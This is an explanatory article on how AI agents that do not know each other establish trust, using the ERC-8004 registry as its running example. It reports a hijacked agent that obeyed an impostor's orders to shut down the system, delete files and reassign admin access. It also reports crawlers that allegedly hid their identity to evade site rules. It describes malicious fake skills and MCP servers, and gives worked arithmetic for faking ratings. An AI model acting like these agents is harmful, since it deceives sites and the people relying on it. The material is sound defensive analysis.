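# Counterfeit agents and dishonest validators: how trust between AI agents is undermined and protected

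## How agents that do not know each other decide whom to trust

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task on someone's behalf by using tools, services or other agents. The term has no settled definition, but this one is close to the working description in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The definition covers both a chat assistant that runs code and a coding agent that works for hours in a software project. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can be held accountable for it.

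An agent in charge of a large job splits it up and delegates the pieces to sub-agents, which may delegate parts of their pieces to others. When one company runs the whole chain, trust is mostly an internal matter, because the company chose the models, wrote the instructions and keeps the logs. Trust is harder to establish when the agent in charge hires an agent that a stranger runs. It picks that agent from a directory, sends it data and money, and acts on what comes back, perhaps without any person on either side looking at the exchange.

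Much of the infrastructure for this already exists. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data sources. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and message each other. Each agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a known web address that lists its identity, skills and contact points. x402, a payment protocol led by Coinbase, lets a seller's server answer a web request with a bill that the buying agent can pay immediately.

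None of these helps an agent choose a counterparty; *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) observes that they all assume the choice has already been made. Singh writes for Alchemy, which sells blockchain infrastructure and so has an interest in the gap, but an academic paper, *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), takes much the same view. It describes A2A as a good fit for organisations that know the participants beforehand. A2A is weak among strangers because it has no shared ratings, no money at risk and no proof that an agent did its work correctly.

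### What a signature proves

Nearly every mechanism for trust between agents uses digital signatures, which prove less than they may seem to. A signer has two keys, a private one kept secret and a public one given to others. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a number, called the signature, which anyone can check against the public key. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the message is true. A fraudster can sign a lie with a valid signature, and can generate a thousand more key pairs for free.

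Hu and Rong apply this to agent cards, whose contents remain an unverified claim even when a signature and a secure connection protect the card on its way to the reader. Naming services go a step further. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification that lets an agent show that its identity belongs to a particular internet domain, that its registration is current and that it holds the right key. This makes it harder for a stranger to pose as a known company's payment agent, but it doesn't establish whether the company's agent is any good or whether the company is honest. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a design for scoring agents that builds on such identity records, begins with a payment agent that has confirmed everything about an invoicing agent's identity and still cannot tell whether to trust it with $50,000.

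### ERC-8004, a public registry for strangers

ERC-8004 is a public attempt to supply the missing information, and it serves as a running example here because anyone can read its rules and records. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first proposed it, in *ERC-8004*, as an extension of A2A. After a redesign, it went live on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly and on which anyone can run small programs called contracts. No company can quietly edit a rating there or expel an agent, but no company screens new agents either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-May 2026 the registry held more than 170,000 agents, most of them placeholders, across three blockchains.

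The design has three registries, each of which stores as little as possible on the ledger and points to longer files elsewhere. For ratings and checks, the ledger can also store a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone changes the contents.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The operator writes this file, which contains the agent's name, a description, the addresses of its A2A and MCP services and, optionally, the kinds of evidence it offers to those who want to check it. To change the agent's payment address, the operator must supply a signature from the new wallet, and the registry clears the address whenever the token is transferred. Matos explains in *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust* that this is meant to prevent an attacker from keeping an agent's good name while redirecting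 its income. But the token is an ordinary tradable asset, so an operator can sell an agent's identity along with its history. The standard published by Ethereum also acknowledges that the cryptography ties the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

Ratings go into the Reputation Registry. Any address on the blockchain may rate an agent, except those of the agent's own owner and operators. A rating is a number, which may be negative, with up to two labels such as "uptime" and an optional link to a longer file. That file can name the task and include the receipt for an x402 payment. A client can withdraw a rating, but the record of it stays, and anyone can attach a reply. An earlier version of the standard let clients rate an agent only after the agent had authorised them, and was published with a warning that fake clients could still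 inflate a reputation. The live version doesn't require this authorisation.

The registry does not contain an overall score for each agent. Singh says this was deliberate, because participants in the public discussion expected a single official score to invite gaming and monopoly. According to the documentation in Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, an adaptation of the contracts for another blockchain, a program requesting a summary of an agent's ratings must first name the reviewers to count. This leaves outside scoring services or the hiring agent with the difficult task of deciding whose ratings to trust. Matos suspects that whoever filters the ratings best could become the kind of gatekeeper the design was meant to avoid.

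The Validation Registry is for work where clients' opinions are not a reliable enough guide. An agent's owner or operator chooses the validator, a third party that checks the work, even though the owner or operator is on the side being checked. It then posts a link to the material, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100 and, optionally, a link to its evidence. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at risk, verify a cryptographic proof, or examine a report from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it is running. The standard does not cover rewards or penalties for validators, and as of September 2026 the registry was not yet part of the official deployment.

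### Why a sound model can still trust the wrong party

Suppose a small firm's planning agent has to prepare a supplier contract for signature. The agent is good at correspondence and scheduling but weaker on commercial law, so it looks in the registry for a contract-review agent. One candidate advertises long experience with supply agreements. A scoring service rates it 98 out of 100, based on 212 clients, and it holds a certificate from a validation service. The planning agent checks every signature, and all are valid. It opens an A2A session, sends the contract and pays the x402 bill. The candidate reports nothing unusual, so the planning agent advises the firm to sign.

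In fact, the reviewer's operator wrote all 212 ratings using its own wallets, and the validation service passes everyone who pays. The reviewer is a cheap general-purpose model with a short prompt. It missed a clause that gives the firm unlimited liability for the supplier's losses.

The planning agent drew sensible conclusions from a false belief about the reviewer, so it is hard to find a step at which its reasoning failed. Its goals matched the firm's, and nobody had flattered it, worn it down or hidden instructions in its input (an attack known as prompt injection).

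An agent chooses a counterparty based on its beliefs about who runs the counterparty, how earlier jobs went and which model is really answering. It cannot establish these facts by reasoning alone, so it relies on registries, ratings and certificates. Someone who can forge those sources can therefore influence what the agent believes. Training a model to resist manipulation improves how it handles what it reads, but does not ensure that the information is true, for example that a stranger's 212 clients exist.

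A little arithmetic shows how much a better model can still do. Say the planning agent starts from even odds that a candidate is competent, and expects 95 per cent of competent reviewers and 5 per cent of incompetent ones to have a record this good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then gives

P(competent | good record) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

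Now suppose incompetent reviewers can buy the same record for almost nothing, so that 95 per cent of them have it too. The formula then returns 0.5, the probability the agent started with. A naive agent keeps using the first figure. One that accounts for how cheaply ratings can be faked uses the second, which is a real improvement because it no longer hires a bad reviewer with misplaced confidence. But it is left to hire no one or choose at random, and the competent reviewer is as hard to find as before. To improve on that, someone has to make the good record harder to fake.

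Others reach similar conclusions from the engineering side. The Frontier Model Forum treats the model as one of several layers that need protection, and warns that an agent can keep a flawed premise in its memory long after the source is gone. If the planning agent had wrongly recorded a reviewer as reliable, it would hire that reviewer again next month. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposal for a trust protocol between agents, cites earlier work by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues on the danger of giving a language model sole charge of security procedures. That danger supports using mechanisms that work independently of the model.

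### When the agent can check for itself

For many jobs, an agent can check the work itself instead of relying on ratings. It can run tests on code it has bought, or recompute a total. Even when it hires another agent to review a contract, it can first send the reviewer a sample contract with a known trap in it, and later confirm that every clause the report quotes is really in the contract. An agent that knows enough law can skip the hire and read the contract itself.

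Checking is no longer worthwhile, though, once it takes about as much work as the job. To find out whether the reviewer overlooked a clause, somebody has to review the contract again. The planning agent could hire a second reviewer and compare the results, but it would have to rely on the same registry and similar ratings, and if one operator runs both reviewers, they will agree. The sample contract exposes an incompetent reviewer, but not one that performs well on small jobs and cheats on a big one. Hu and Rong write more generally that verification requires a task that someone can specify and check, and that purely cryptographic methods can be too resource-intensive or impractical for agents that coordinate in real time.

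Some facts leave no mark on the work an agent receives, so the agent cannot check them. For example, it cannot tell from a report whether the reviewer's operator kept a copy of a confidential contract. It learns other facts too late, as when a liability clause does no harm until a dispute three years later. And some work consists of judgment, so running the job again gives a second opinion rather than a correct answer. In the Ethereum Magicians forum's thread on *ERC-8004*, the operator of a validator that gives such judgments concedes that nobody can objectively penalise an individual judgment as they could a faulty re-run. In the operator's view, the verdicts get their value from the validator's long-run record. An agent that wanted to avoid relying on reputation therefore still has to rely on the validator's.

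### Six grounds for trust

If an agent cannot verify everything, it needs other grounds. Hu and Rong distinguish six, and the contract reviewer could offer any of them.

The easiest basis for trust to produce is the claim, an agent's description of itself. Agents need claims because no outside authority could track who is available at any given minute, but anyone can write a false one. Hu and Rong use "brief" to mean a credential, usually a signed statement from a third party that something is true of the agent. A clever prompt can't produce a valid signature from a bar association. But the issuer may be careless or corrupt, and a credential can remain in force for a while after the agent gets worse. Credentials are also coarse, so one for consumer contracts is weak evidence of competence in shipping.

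Reputation covers qualities that formal tests cannot measure, but it is slow to reflect changes in behaviour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. A reputation score of 98 might be enough for a parking permit but too low for a contract with unlimited liability. The paper also notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Its overall score is then misleading even though each rating is honest.

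An operator who posts a stake locks up money and loses it if misconduct is proven, which is known as slashing. This deters only operators who care about the loss, and only if someone detects the misconduct. As a rough rule, cheating is profitable when the gain exceeds the stake multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a $1,000 stake with a one-in-ten chance of detection deters thefts below about $100. A larger stake deters larger thefts but shuts out small honest operators. In the case of the contract reviewer, someone must also decide whether a missed clause was misconduct or an ordinary mistake.

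Proof depends least on an agent's history, so a hiring agent can accept it from a complete stranger. A report from a trusted execution environment (TEE) can show which program ran, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without exposing its data. But as Hu and Rong write, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." An agent can prove that it ran exactly as specified and still be bad at reviewing contracts.

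The last ground is constraint, which they call a substitute for trust. The planning agent can strip the names from the contract before sending it, and the firm can keep signing authority out of every agent's reach. These limits hold even if the reviewer is dishonest, but they do little about a false report returned through the permitted channel.

Hu and Rong conclude that none of the six is enough alone. They recommend accepting claims and credentials for low-stakes work, requiring proof and stake for actions that could do serious damage, and using reputation to rank candidates but never to waive a safety check. They compare designs and their known weaknesses but do not test the combinations against attackers. This is typical of the field. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, finds that most work still consists of local protocols, architectural proposals and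 isolated prototypes. Under Hu and Rong's advice, the planning agent could have used the score of 98 to draw up a shortlist, but it would have needed something harder to fake before telling the firm to sign.

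## What makes an agent counterfeit

The contract reviewer that misled the planning agent had an invented record and falsely claimed expertise, but its operator had not used anyone else's name. If the planning agent had checked who ran the reviewer, it would have found nothing wrong, and the firm would still have signed a bad contract.

An agent is counterfeit if somebody presents it with a materially false claim about who runs it, how many independent parties it represents, what it is or can do, or what record it has. A false claim is material if the party relying on it would have decided differently knowing the truth, so a grand product name doesn't count. Whoever makes the claim must also know that it is false or not care whether it is, so honest mistakes don't count either. Since a check usually tests only one claim, it helps to sort counterfeit agents by which claim is false.

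*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) defines an agent's identity more broadly, as the continuing match between what people declare it to be and what it turns out to do. Any gap between the two is therefore an identity problem, even if nobody lied. It is reasonable for an operator to monitor such gaps, but they are less useful for spotting fraud. As the paper notes, the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a strange answer may not be a sign of fraud.

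### The claims that can be false

Impersonation is a false claim about who runs an agent. For example, a stranger might list a payment agent under a well-known bank's name, or under a name one letter away from it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this "trusted agent spoofing" and includes posing as an MCP service as well as posing as an agent. The impostor benefits from the bank's reputation. But unlike an operator who invents a company, the impostor risks being exposed by the bank, which is a second victim with a reason to complain and can easily show that the agent isn't its own.

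One operator can run many agents without deceiving anyone. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and a company may need that many to serve its customers. The copies become Sybil identities when the operator presents them as independent of each other. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes a forum for AI agents that had about 1.5 million registered agent accounts some two weeks after its launch. Data that the security company Wiz found exposed there linked the accounts to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. This doesn't prove that any of those people meant to deceive, but a reader could have mistaken agreeing posts from one person's 88 accounts for 88 separate opinions.

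Operators can make false claims about what an agent is or can do. They may overstate its skill, or advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, which is called model substitution. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, do not prevent this. Otsuka and colleagues stress that nothing cryptographic ties the card to the model an operator has deployed. There may also be no AI involved. Tran observes that an account on Moltbook could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script written by a person, or a person. Whether a hidden person matters depends on the client. A client who only wants a contract read well may be getting a bargain, but one who was promised that no human would see it has been cheated.

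The last kind of false claim is about the agent's past. An agent may claim jobs that never happened, clients that don't exist or certificates that nobody issued, or it may present another agent's real history as its own. An operator may also drop an identity with a bad record and start again with a blank history, which is called whitewashing. Cisco's catalogue lists identity rotation under "identity obfuscation", along with false claims to be an administrator, because both help an attacker get past controls.

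*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for dealings between agents, defines identity spoofing as an agent's false claim either to come from a trusted developer or to have abilities it lacks. It attributes both to self-declared names that are not tied to a developer, code or operator. Tying names to these would expose false claims about the developer but would do much less to expose false claims about abilities.

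### Agents that are hijacked, mistaken or empty

A hijacked agent is a genuine one that somebody else has taken control of. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an experiment in which a person changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner, then wrote to the agent in a different channel. The agent accepted the name as proof of identity and complied with requests to shut the system down, delete files and reassign administrator access. The agent was genuine because it was the one its owner had set up, even though the person instructing it was an impostor. The researchers suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent user number as well as the display name, but warn that this works on one platform and gets harder when an agent operates across several.

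While a hijacker controls an agent, the claim about who runs it is also false, so hijacking closely resembles impersonation. The two need different defences because a good check can catch an impostor's imitation of an identity, whereas a hijacker has the real one. On Moltbook, the exposed data included roughly 1.5 million access tokens, the codes agents used to prove their identity to the site. Anyone with a valid token could edit an agent's posts or act in its name, and other agents would have seen the right account with its true history. The remedy in that case is to cancel the tokens and return the accounts to their owners, whereas a registry that finds a counterfeit should remove it.

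An agent can also be sincerely wrong. A competent reviewer with an honest record will sometimes miss a clause, and an operator may believe in a product that doesn't work well. The client loses just as much money as it would to a counterfeit. But an honest operator who sees poor test results can correct the listing, while a counterfeiter has a strong incentive to cheat on the next test. A single bad job is weak evidence of which of the two the client has hired, and finding that two hundred of the agent's supposed clients don't exist is much stronger evidence.

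Xiong and colleagues found that most registrations in ERC-8004's registry are empty. Many people register a name to experiment or to reserve it, and a placeholder that offers no service doesn't deceive anyone who tries to hire it. It becomes counterfeit if its operator advertises a working service that doesn't exist, or uses it to pose as an independent client. Anyone who quotes the registry's size as the number of working agents also misleads people, but the fault is theirs rather than the registrants'.

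### Bots under the names of AI agents

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that falsely claimed to come from a widely used consumer AI agent. Pogorelec (2026) reports the case in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, using data from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. Attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, whereas a real shopping assistant looks at products and usually has the correct password.

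The fake visits to this one site came to about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. A shop that screened visitors by name would have had to either let the attackers through or turn away real customers. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, where an impostor can do serious harm.

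In August 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported a similar forgery involving crawlers, the programs AI companies use to fetch web pages. Crawlers are agents only in a loose sense, but the case is an unusually clear example of how a false name can be exposed. A cluster of scanners used 13 crawler names from eight companies while searching websites for files that hold passwords and access keys. Requests under six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, came from the same 824 internet addresses in almost equal volume.

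A visiting program writes the line of text that gives its name, and the forged line for Anthropic's crawler was identical to the real one. But the companies also publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the scanners' 824 addresses was on any of the lists. Thousands of visits under the name of Anthropic's crawler did come from Anthropic's published addresses during the same weeks, so checking addresses identifies the real crawler as well as the fake. Under the six names, the scanners also never requested the file in which a website sets out its rules for crawlers, which Anthropic's real crawler requested more than any other file. One of the six names, Google-Extended, is a term website owners put in their rules to keep their pages out of AI training. No real crawler uses it, so all 263,849 visits under it were forged.

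GreyNoise cautions that the requests it sees do not show that any website handed over a file or that anyone was harmed, and it does not name a culprit. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a similar operation in which one actor posed as 32 different AI bots to hunt for credentials.

### Counterfeit tools for agents

An agent gains new abilities by loading skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task, and by connecting to MCP servers. Skills and MCP servers are tools rather than agents, but agents and their users choose them from public registries on much the same evidence they use to choose agents, and publishers can lie about the same things.

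*AgentBaiting*, published by the security company Island on 20 July 2026, describes an operation called FakeGit. About 6,600 profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub created about 7,600 malicious repositories, or project pages. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers. The wave of AI-themed projects grew through March and peaked in April.

The attackers combined several false claims. One profile copied much of a real developer's profile, under a name that differed by a single character. One project took the name of a collection of skills with more than 67,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. It had 63 stars of its own, enough to look established at a glance. Another advertised a connection to the data platform Databricks with 263 tools, but the download contained only malware that steals passwords and active login sessions. The file names varied from project to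 project, but the structure inside the downloads stayed the same, which links the projects to one campaign.

Island found more than 600 listings for these tools in public registries, but could not determine whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries reproduced the attacker's description and installation instructions. A user who found the same tool in two of these registries might have taken the second listing as confirmation of the first, although both repeated the attacker's claims.

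Island also tested whether AI assistants would find the malicious projects without being given a link. It asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts, with installation instructions. Claude Code found one legitimate project and one from the campaign. It recommended the legitimate one but presented the other as a usable alternative and repeated the attacker's instructions. In other runs, it looked more closely, recognised the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the malicious project. When Island asked for a free MCP server for Walmart data, Gemini put a malicious project first, and ChatGPT listed the same one among three options and called it the best place to start.

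Island's examples show that the assistants could make the mistake, but Island gives no failure rate. In its report on the case, The Hacker News wrote that an agent could end up doing what the attacker wants with no human involved, which is more than the tests showed. In the runs Island describes, the assistants passed a link or instructions to a user, who would still have had to download and run the file.

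The 14 million downloads reported in this case are best read as evidence that the FakeGit operation was large. The figure covers about 200 repositories from the whole operation, which imitated ordinary programming and business software as well as AI tools, so it doesn't measure downloads of fake AI tools alone. It also doesn't measure the number of victims. One person or machine can download a file many times, security scanners fetch files to inspect them, attackers can inflate the count to make a project look popular, and many people who download a file never open it. The figure could also be too low for the whole campaign, because thousands of the other repositories stored the malware where GitHub doesn't publish download counts.

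A smaller case from earlier in the year shows in more detail how someone can manufacture a reputation. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), published on 5 February by Straiker, another security company, describes the cloning of an MCP server that lets AI assistants read sleep and health data from the Oura ring. An engineer at OpenAI had written the genuine version. According to Straiker, the attackers set up at least five GitHub accounts that copied the project and one another's other work, so that each seemed to belong to an active community. About a month later, a new account published a version containing malware and listed the fake accounts as contributors. The attackers then got this version into genuine MCP registries, where it appeared beside legitimate projects. Its source code matched the original, and the malware was in an extra file in the download.

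Straiker recognised the deception from the contributor list, which included the suspect accounts but left out the engineer who had written the software. The accounts were also recently created and had been active in the same short periods. These signs are good evidence that the malicious copy was not what it appeared to be, but weaker evidence about each account, because a real developer who copies a harmless project leaves similar traces. The number of fake accounts is therefore Straiker's inference, and a mistake would mean listing an innocent person's account as fake.

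In both cases a careful user could at least have noticed that the download didn't fit the description. That was harder in a campaign that the company AIR Security exposed on 26 November 2026, in which attackers published supposedly improved versions of popular skills for coding agents. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these skills did their advertised jobs while installing a program that steals credentials. The false claim was that they were simply improved editions of trusted tools, so anyone who tested only whether a skill worked would have found nothing wrong.

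ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) counts 487 public repositories, but this total combines different kinds of repository. It includes 413 forks, which are copies that any GitHub user can make with a click, so many may belong to people who were deceived. Another 20 were real developers' projects that the attackers hijacked, using a stolen access token to alter them. All 20 would have passed a check on the publisher's identity. A public directory still listed one of the malicious skills with three security audits marked as passed.

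All these figures come from companies that sell protection against the threats they count, which gives the companies a reason to prefer large numbers. But GreyNoise published its 824 addresses and Island published its list of repositories, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. *Developers in the Crosshairs*, from a second company, Netskope, also describes AI-themed repositories that delivered malware of the same family as FakeGit's. It is well supported that these campaigns exist, but estimates of their total size depend on how each company decided what to count as part of them.

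### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose a company buys contract review from a supplier and lists it under its own brand. This is ordinary commerce, and a client who only wants the contract read well loses nothing as long as the company takes responsibility for the result. The listing becomes counterfeit if the company claims to have built its own specialist model and clients choose it for that reason. A subtler case is when the planning agent hires a second reviewer to check the first, and both turn out to resell the same service. If the sellers advertised themselves as independent, they misrepresented the number of parties, even if they told the truth about their abilities and names, and the second opinion is worth very little.

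When an operator sells an agent's ERC-8004 identity, the clients' ratings stay unchanged and the ledger publicly records the transfer. Whether the new owner is deceiving people depends on what else came with the token. A buyer who keeps the same model, instructions and staff has bought a working business, but one who takes only the name and runs a cheaper system under it is presenting another agent's record as its own. It is more useful to ask whether the system that earned the ratings still does the work than whether it is "the same agent", because Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent's identity as a bundle of instructions, persona, tools and credentials, all of which can change, with no equivalent of a fingerprint.

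The same question applies when the operator stays the same but silently updates the model. If the listing names a particular model, it is false from the day of the change, and the operator knows it. Even a better model can be a material change, because a client who tested the old one with a sample contract hasn't tested the new one. If the listing promises only contract review, an update breaks no promise, and most clients expect online services to change. The ratings are still a problem, though, because an earlier model earned them. An operator could address this by publishing the date of each update, so that clients can see which ratings came before it.

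Attackers can exploit the same gap between a listing and what lies behind it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports that the security company Zenity found cloned skills to which attackers later added malicious code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that number has the same weaknesses as FakeGit's. A user's inspection on the first day would have been accurate only for that version.

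The hardest case is an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telecoms company began receiving a new stream of automated visits. Pogorelec reports that it grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed the extra security check, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts, all while appearing to use a desktop browser. A software update exposed them, because the company's human customers took about two weeks to move to a new browser version, while the share of this traffic using it went from almost none to around 98 per cent in about 48 hours. That pattern would be expected if a single operator updated all its browsers together. The traffic did no apparent harm, so the visits continued under monitoring.

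Pogorelec does not name the agent. The timing and the disguise fit Meta's Muse, a personal agent discussed in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026). Arkose Labs, which also sells protection against bots, saw visits from Muse rise more than thirtyfold in September. Muse appears to websites as the Chrome browser, and Arkose linked none of its visits to an attack. The company calls it a "non-disclosing good agent". Of the agent visits that Arkose judged legitimate, 97.7 per cent came without a verified identity. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, puts the share of agents that fail to identify themselves properly at 80 per cent. The two companies measured different things, but by either figure, a definition that counted every unidentified agent as counterfeit would include most of the honest ones.

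An agent makes no false claim by staying silent about its identity, and even the name "Chrome" may be accurate if the agent is operating a copy of Chrome. The impression that a person is at the screen is misleading, but whether that matters depends on the website. The telecoms company mainly needed to know that the customer had authorised the visit, and the login and security check gave it some assurance of that. An opinion poll, or a ticket sale with a limit per person, depends on a human being present, so the same disguise would make the agent counterfeit there.

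A website's own rules can also make a false name material. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of repeatedly changing its crawlers' names and network addresses to hide their activity from sites that had told crawlers to stay out. If the accusation is right, the false names were plainly material, because the site owners had already made clear that they would refuse the crawlers if they knew the truth.

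Such blocking also gives harmless agents a reason to hide. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites give an agent acting for a person the same access as that person, and limit how fast it makes requests instead of blocking it. In return, the agent would state in each request who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. Honest agents would then have much less reason to pass as browsers. But the paper compares this statement to the line in which a browser gives its name, the same line that GreyNoise's scanners forged. An attacker could fill in the new fields just as easily, so websites would still need an independent way to check them, like the published address lists used to check crawlers.

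## Many identities under one operator and the ratings they produce

The 212 ratings that misled the planning agent all came from wallets belonging to the reviewer's operator. On the ledger they looked like ratings from 212 clients, because a wallet address doesn't show who controls it. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which argued that one party on an open network can nearly always pass as many. The paper was about programs that store files or run jobs on strangers' computers, but its argument concerns strangers in general, so it applies to agents with little change.

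### Why one party can pass as many

Douceur assumes a network on which every message reaches everyone, nobody can block anybody else, and nobody can break the cryptography. Participants know one another only through messages, and an identity is typically a fingerprint of a public key. Honest participants present one identity each, while dishonest ones present as many as they can get accepted. Real networks give honest participants fewer protections, so an attack that succeeds in this model will also succeed on them.

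A participant that wants to know whether two identities belong to different parties can ask an authority it trusts, test the identities itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur shows that testing and vouching achieve little without a trusted authority.

A test of whether two identities belong to separate parties has to demand something that two parties could do but one could not. One example is a computing puzzle in which the tester sends a random number and the newcomer must find an input containing it whose hash ends in a set number of zeros. The only known method is to try one input after another, so an answer is evidence of work. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An operator with a thousand times as much computing power as that participant can solve a thousand puzzles in the same time, and so present a thousand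 identities.

The tests also have to take place at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of names, one after another. A registry that accepts newcomers at any hour cannot test them all at once.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, five dishonest parties can vouch for any number of invented identities. Fewer than five can do the same if they have enough computing power to get five identities through the tests. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities when honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants, it can pass the tests of each group of five under a different name and end up with 20 accepted identities. A system designed to tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest would then be safe only while fewer than about one in sixty of its participants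 were dishonest.

Douceur concludes that, without an authority, a system can prevent one operator from holding many identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all check all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

Each way around the argument rejects one of its premises. Certification rejects the premise that there is no authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls it the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but points out that Douceur offers no method for making sure each party gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person and later cancel lost or stolen certificates. Binding an agent to an accountable operator is a form of certification. The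 authority can also be easy to overlook. Douceur mentions a storage system that identified machines by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that coordinates those addresses. He warns that an unrelated change to the address system could unintentionally remove this protection.

Charging a fee for each identity prevents an operator from using the same resources to support one identity after another. Money spent on one fee can't be spent on the next, so a thousand identities require a thousand fees. A rich attacker can still pay them, and the attack becomes unprofitable only if the fee is higher than what one more identity earns. A deposit that is soon returned works more like a puzzle, because the operator can reuse the money for the next identity just as it can reuse a computer to solve the next puzzle.

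A hiring agent can also stop treating every reviewer as a stranger and count only those it has dealt with or whom its acquaintances trust, which is the idea behind trust graphs. Or it can accept the whole argument and avoid decisions that depend on the number of identities. If it sends the contract reviewer a sample contract with a trap it already knows about, the result is the same whether the operator has one wallet or 212.

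ERC-8004 relies on neither certification nor a substantial fee. On Base, one of the three blockchains where researchers have studied the registry, the median fee for submitting a rating is about a quarter of a cent.

### How to move an average

A plain average gives every rating the same weight. Say an agent has n ratings with mean m, so that they add up to nm. One more rating, x, changes the average to (nm + x)/(n + 1). To bring it to a target t, an attacker solves for x:

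x = (n + 1)t − nm.

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 70, a single rating of 490 raises its average to 90 (21 × 90 − 20 × 70 = 490). An earlier draft of ERC-8004 limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have ruled out such a rating. The live contracts accept values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸ so that a rating can also record a response time or a sum of money.

A long honest record gives little protection, because the size of the single rating an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of existing ratings. The most-rated agent in the data Xiong and colleagues collected had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

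Suppose instead that the scale has a maximum, V. The attacker now has to submit several top ratings. After k of them the average is (nm + kV)/(n + k), and setting this equal to t gives

k = n(t − m)/(V − t),

rounded up to a whole number. With V = 100, the agent in the example needs 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 ratings of 100. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, they cost about 11 cents. On Ethereum, where the median fee is $0.055, they cost $2.20.

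The last few points are the most expensive, because V − t shrinks as the target approaches the maximum. Reaching 99 would take 580 ratings, though that still costs only $1.57 on Base. Damaging a competitor is cheaper than promoting oneself. If the lowest rating is zero, lowering an average from m to t takes n(m − t)/t ratings. For an agent with 20 ratings, falling from 90 to 70 takes six zeros, while rising from 70 to 90 takes 40 ratings of 100.

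A single identity is enough for this arithmetic to work. On Base, one address rated the same agent 1,181 times. If the reader counts each reviewer only once, an attacker who wants 40 ratings to count needs 40 wallets. Using the median instead of the mean would neutralise the rating of 490, but an attacker who outnumbers the honest reviewers can move the median too.

In practice, an operator with many identities has very few honest reviewers to outnumber. The average rated agent had 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

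An average can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because reviewers use the same field for different things. Of 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were labelled as revenues. If someone adds a truthful revenue figure of 1,640 to 20 ratings averaging 70, the plain average rises to about 145. Filtering by label only partly helps. Ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

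ERC-8004 requires a caller to name the reviewers whose ratings should count. This protects the caller only if it can tell real reviewers from fake ones, and the measurements suggest that telling them apart would be difficult.

### What the ERC-8004 registry contained

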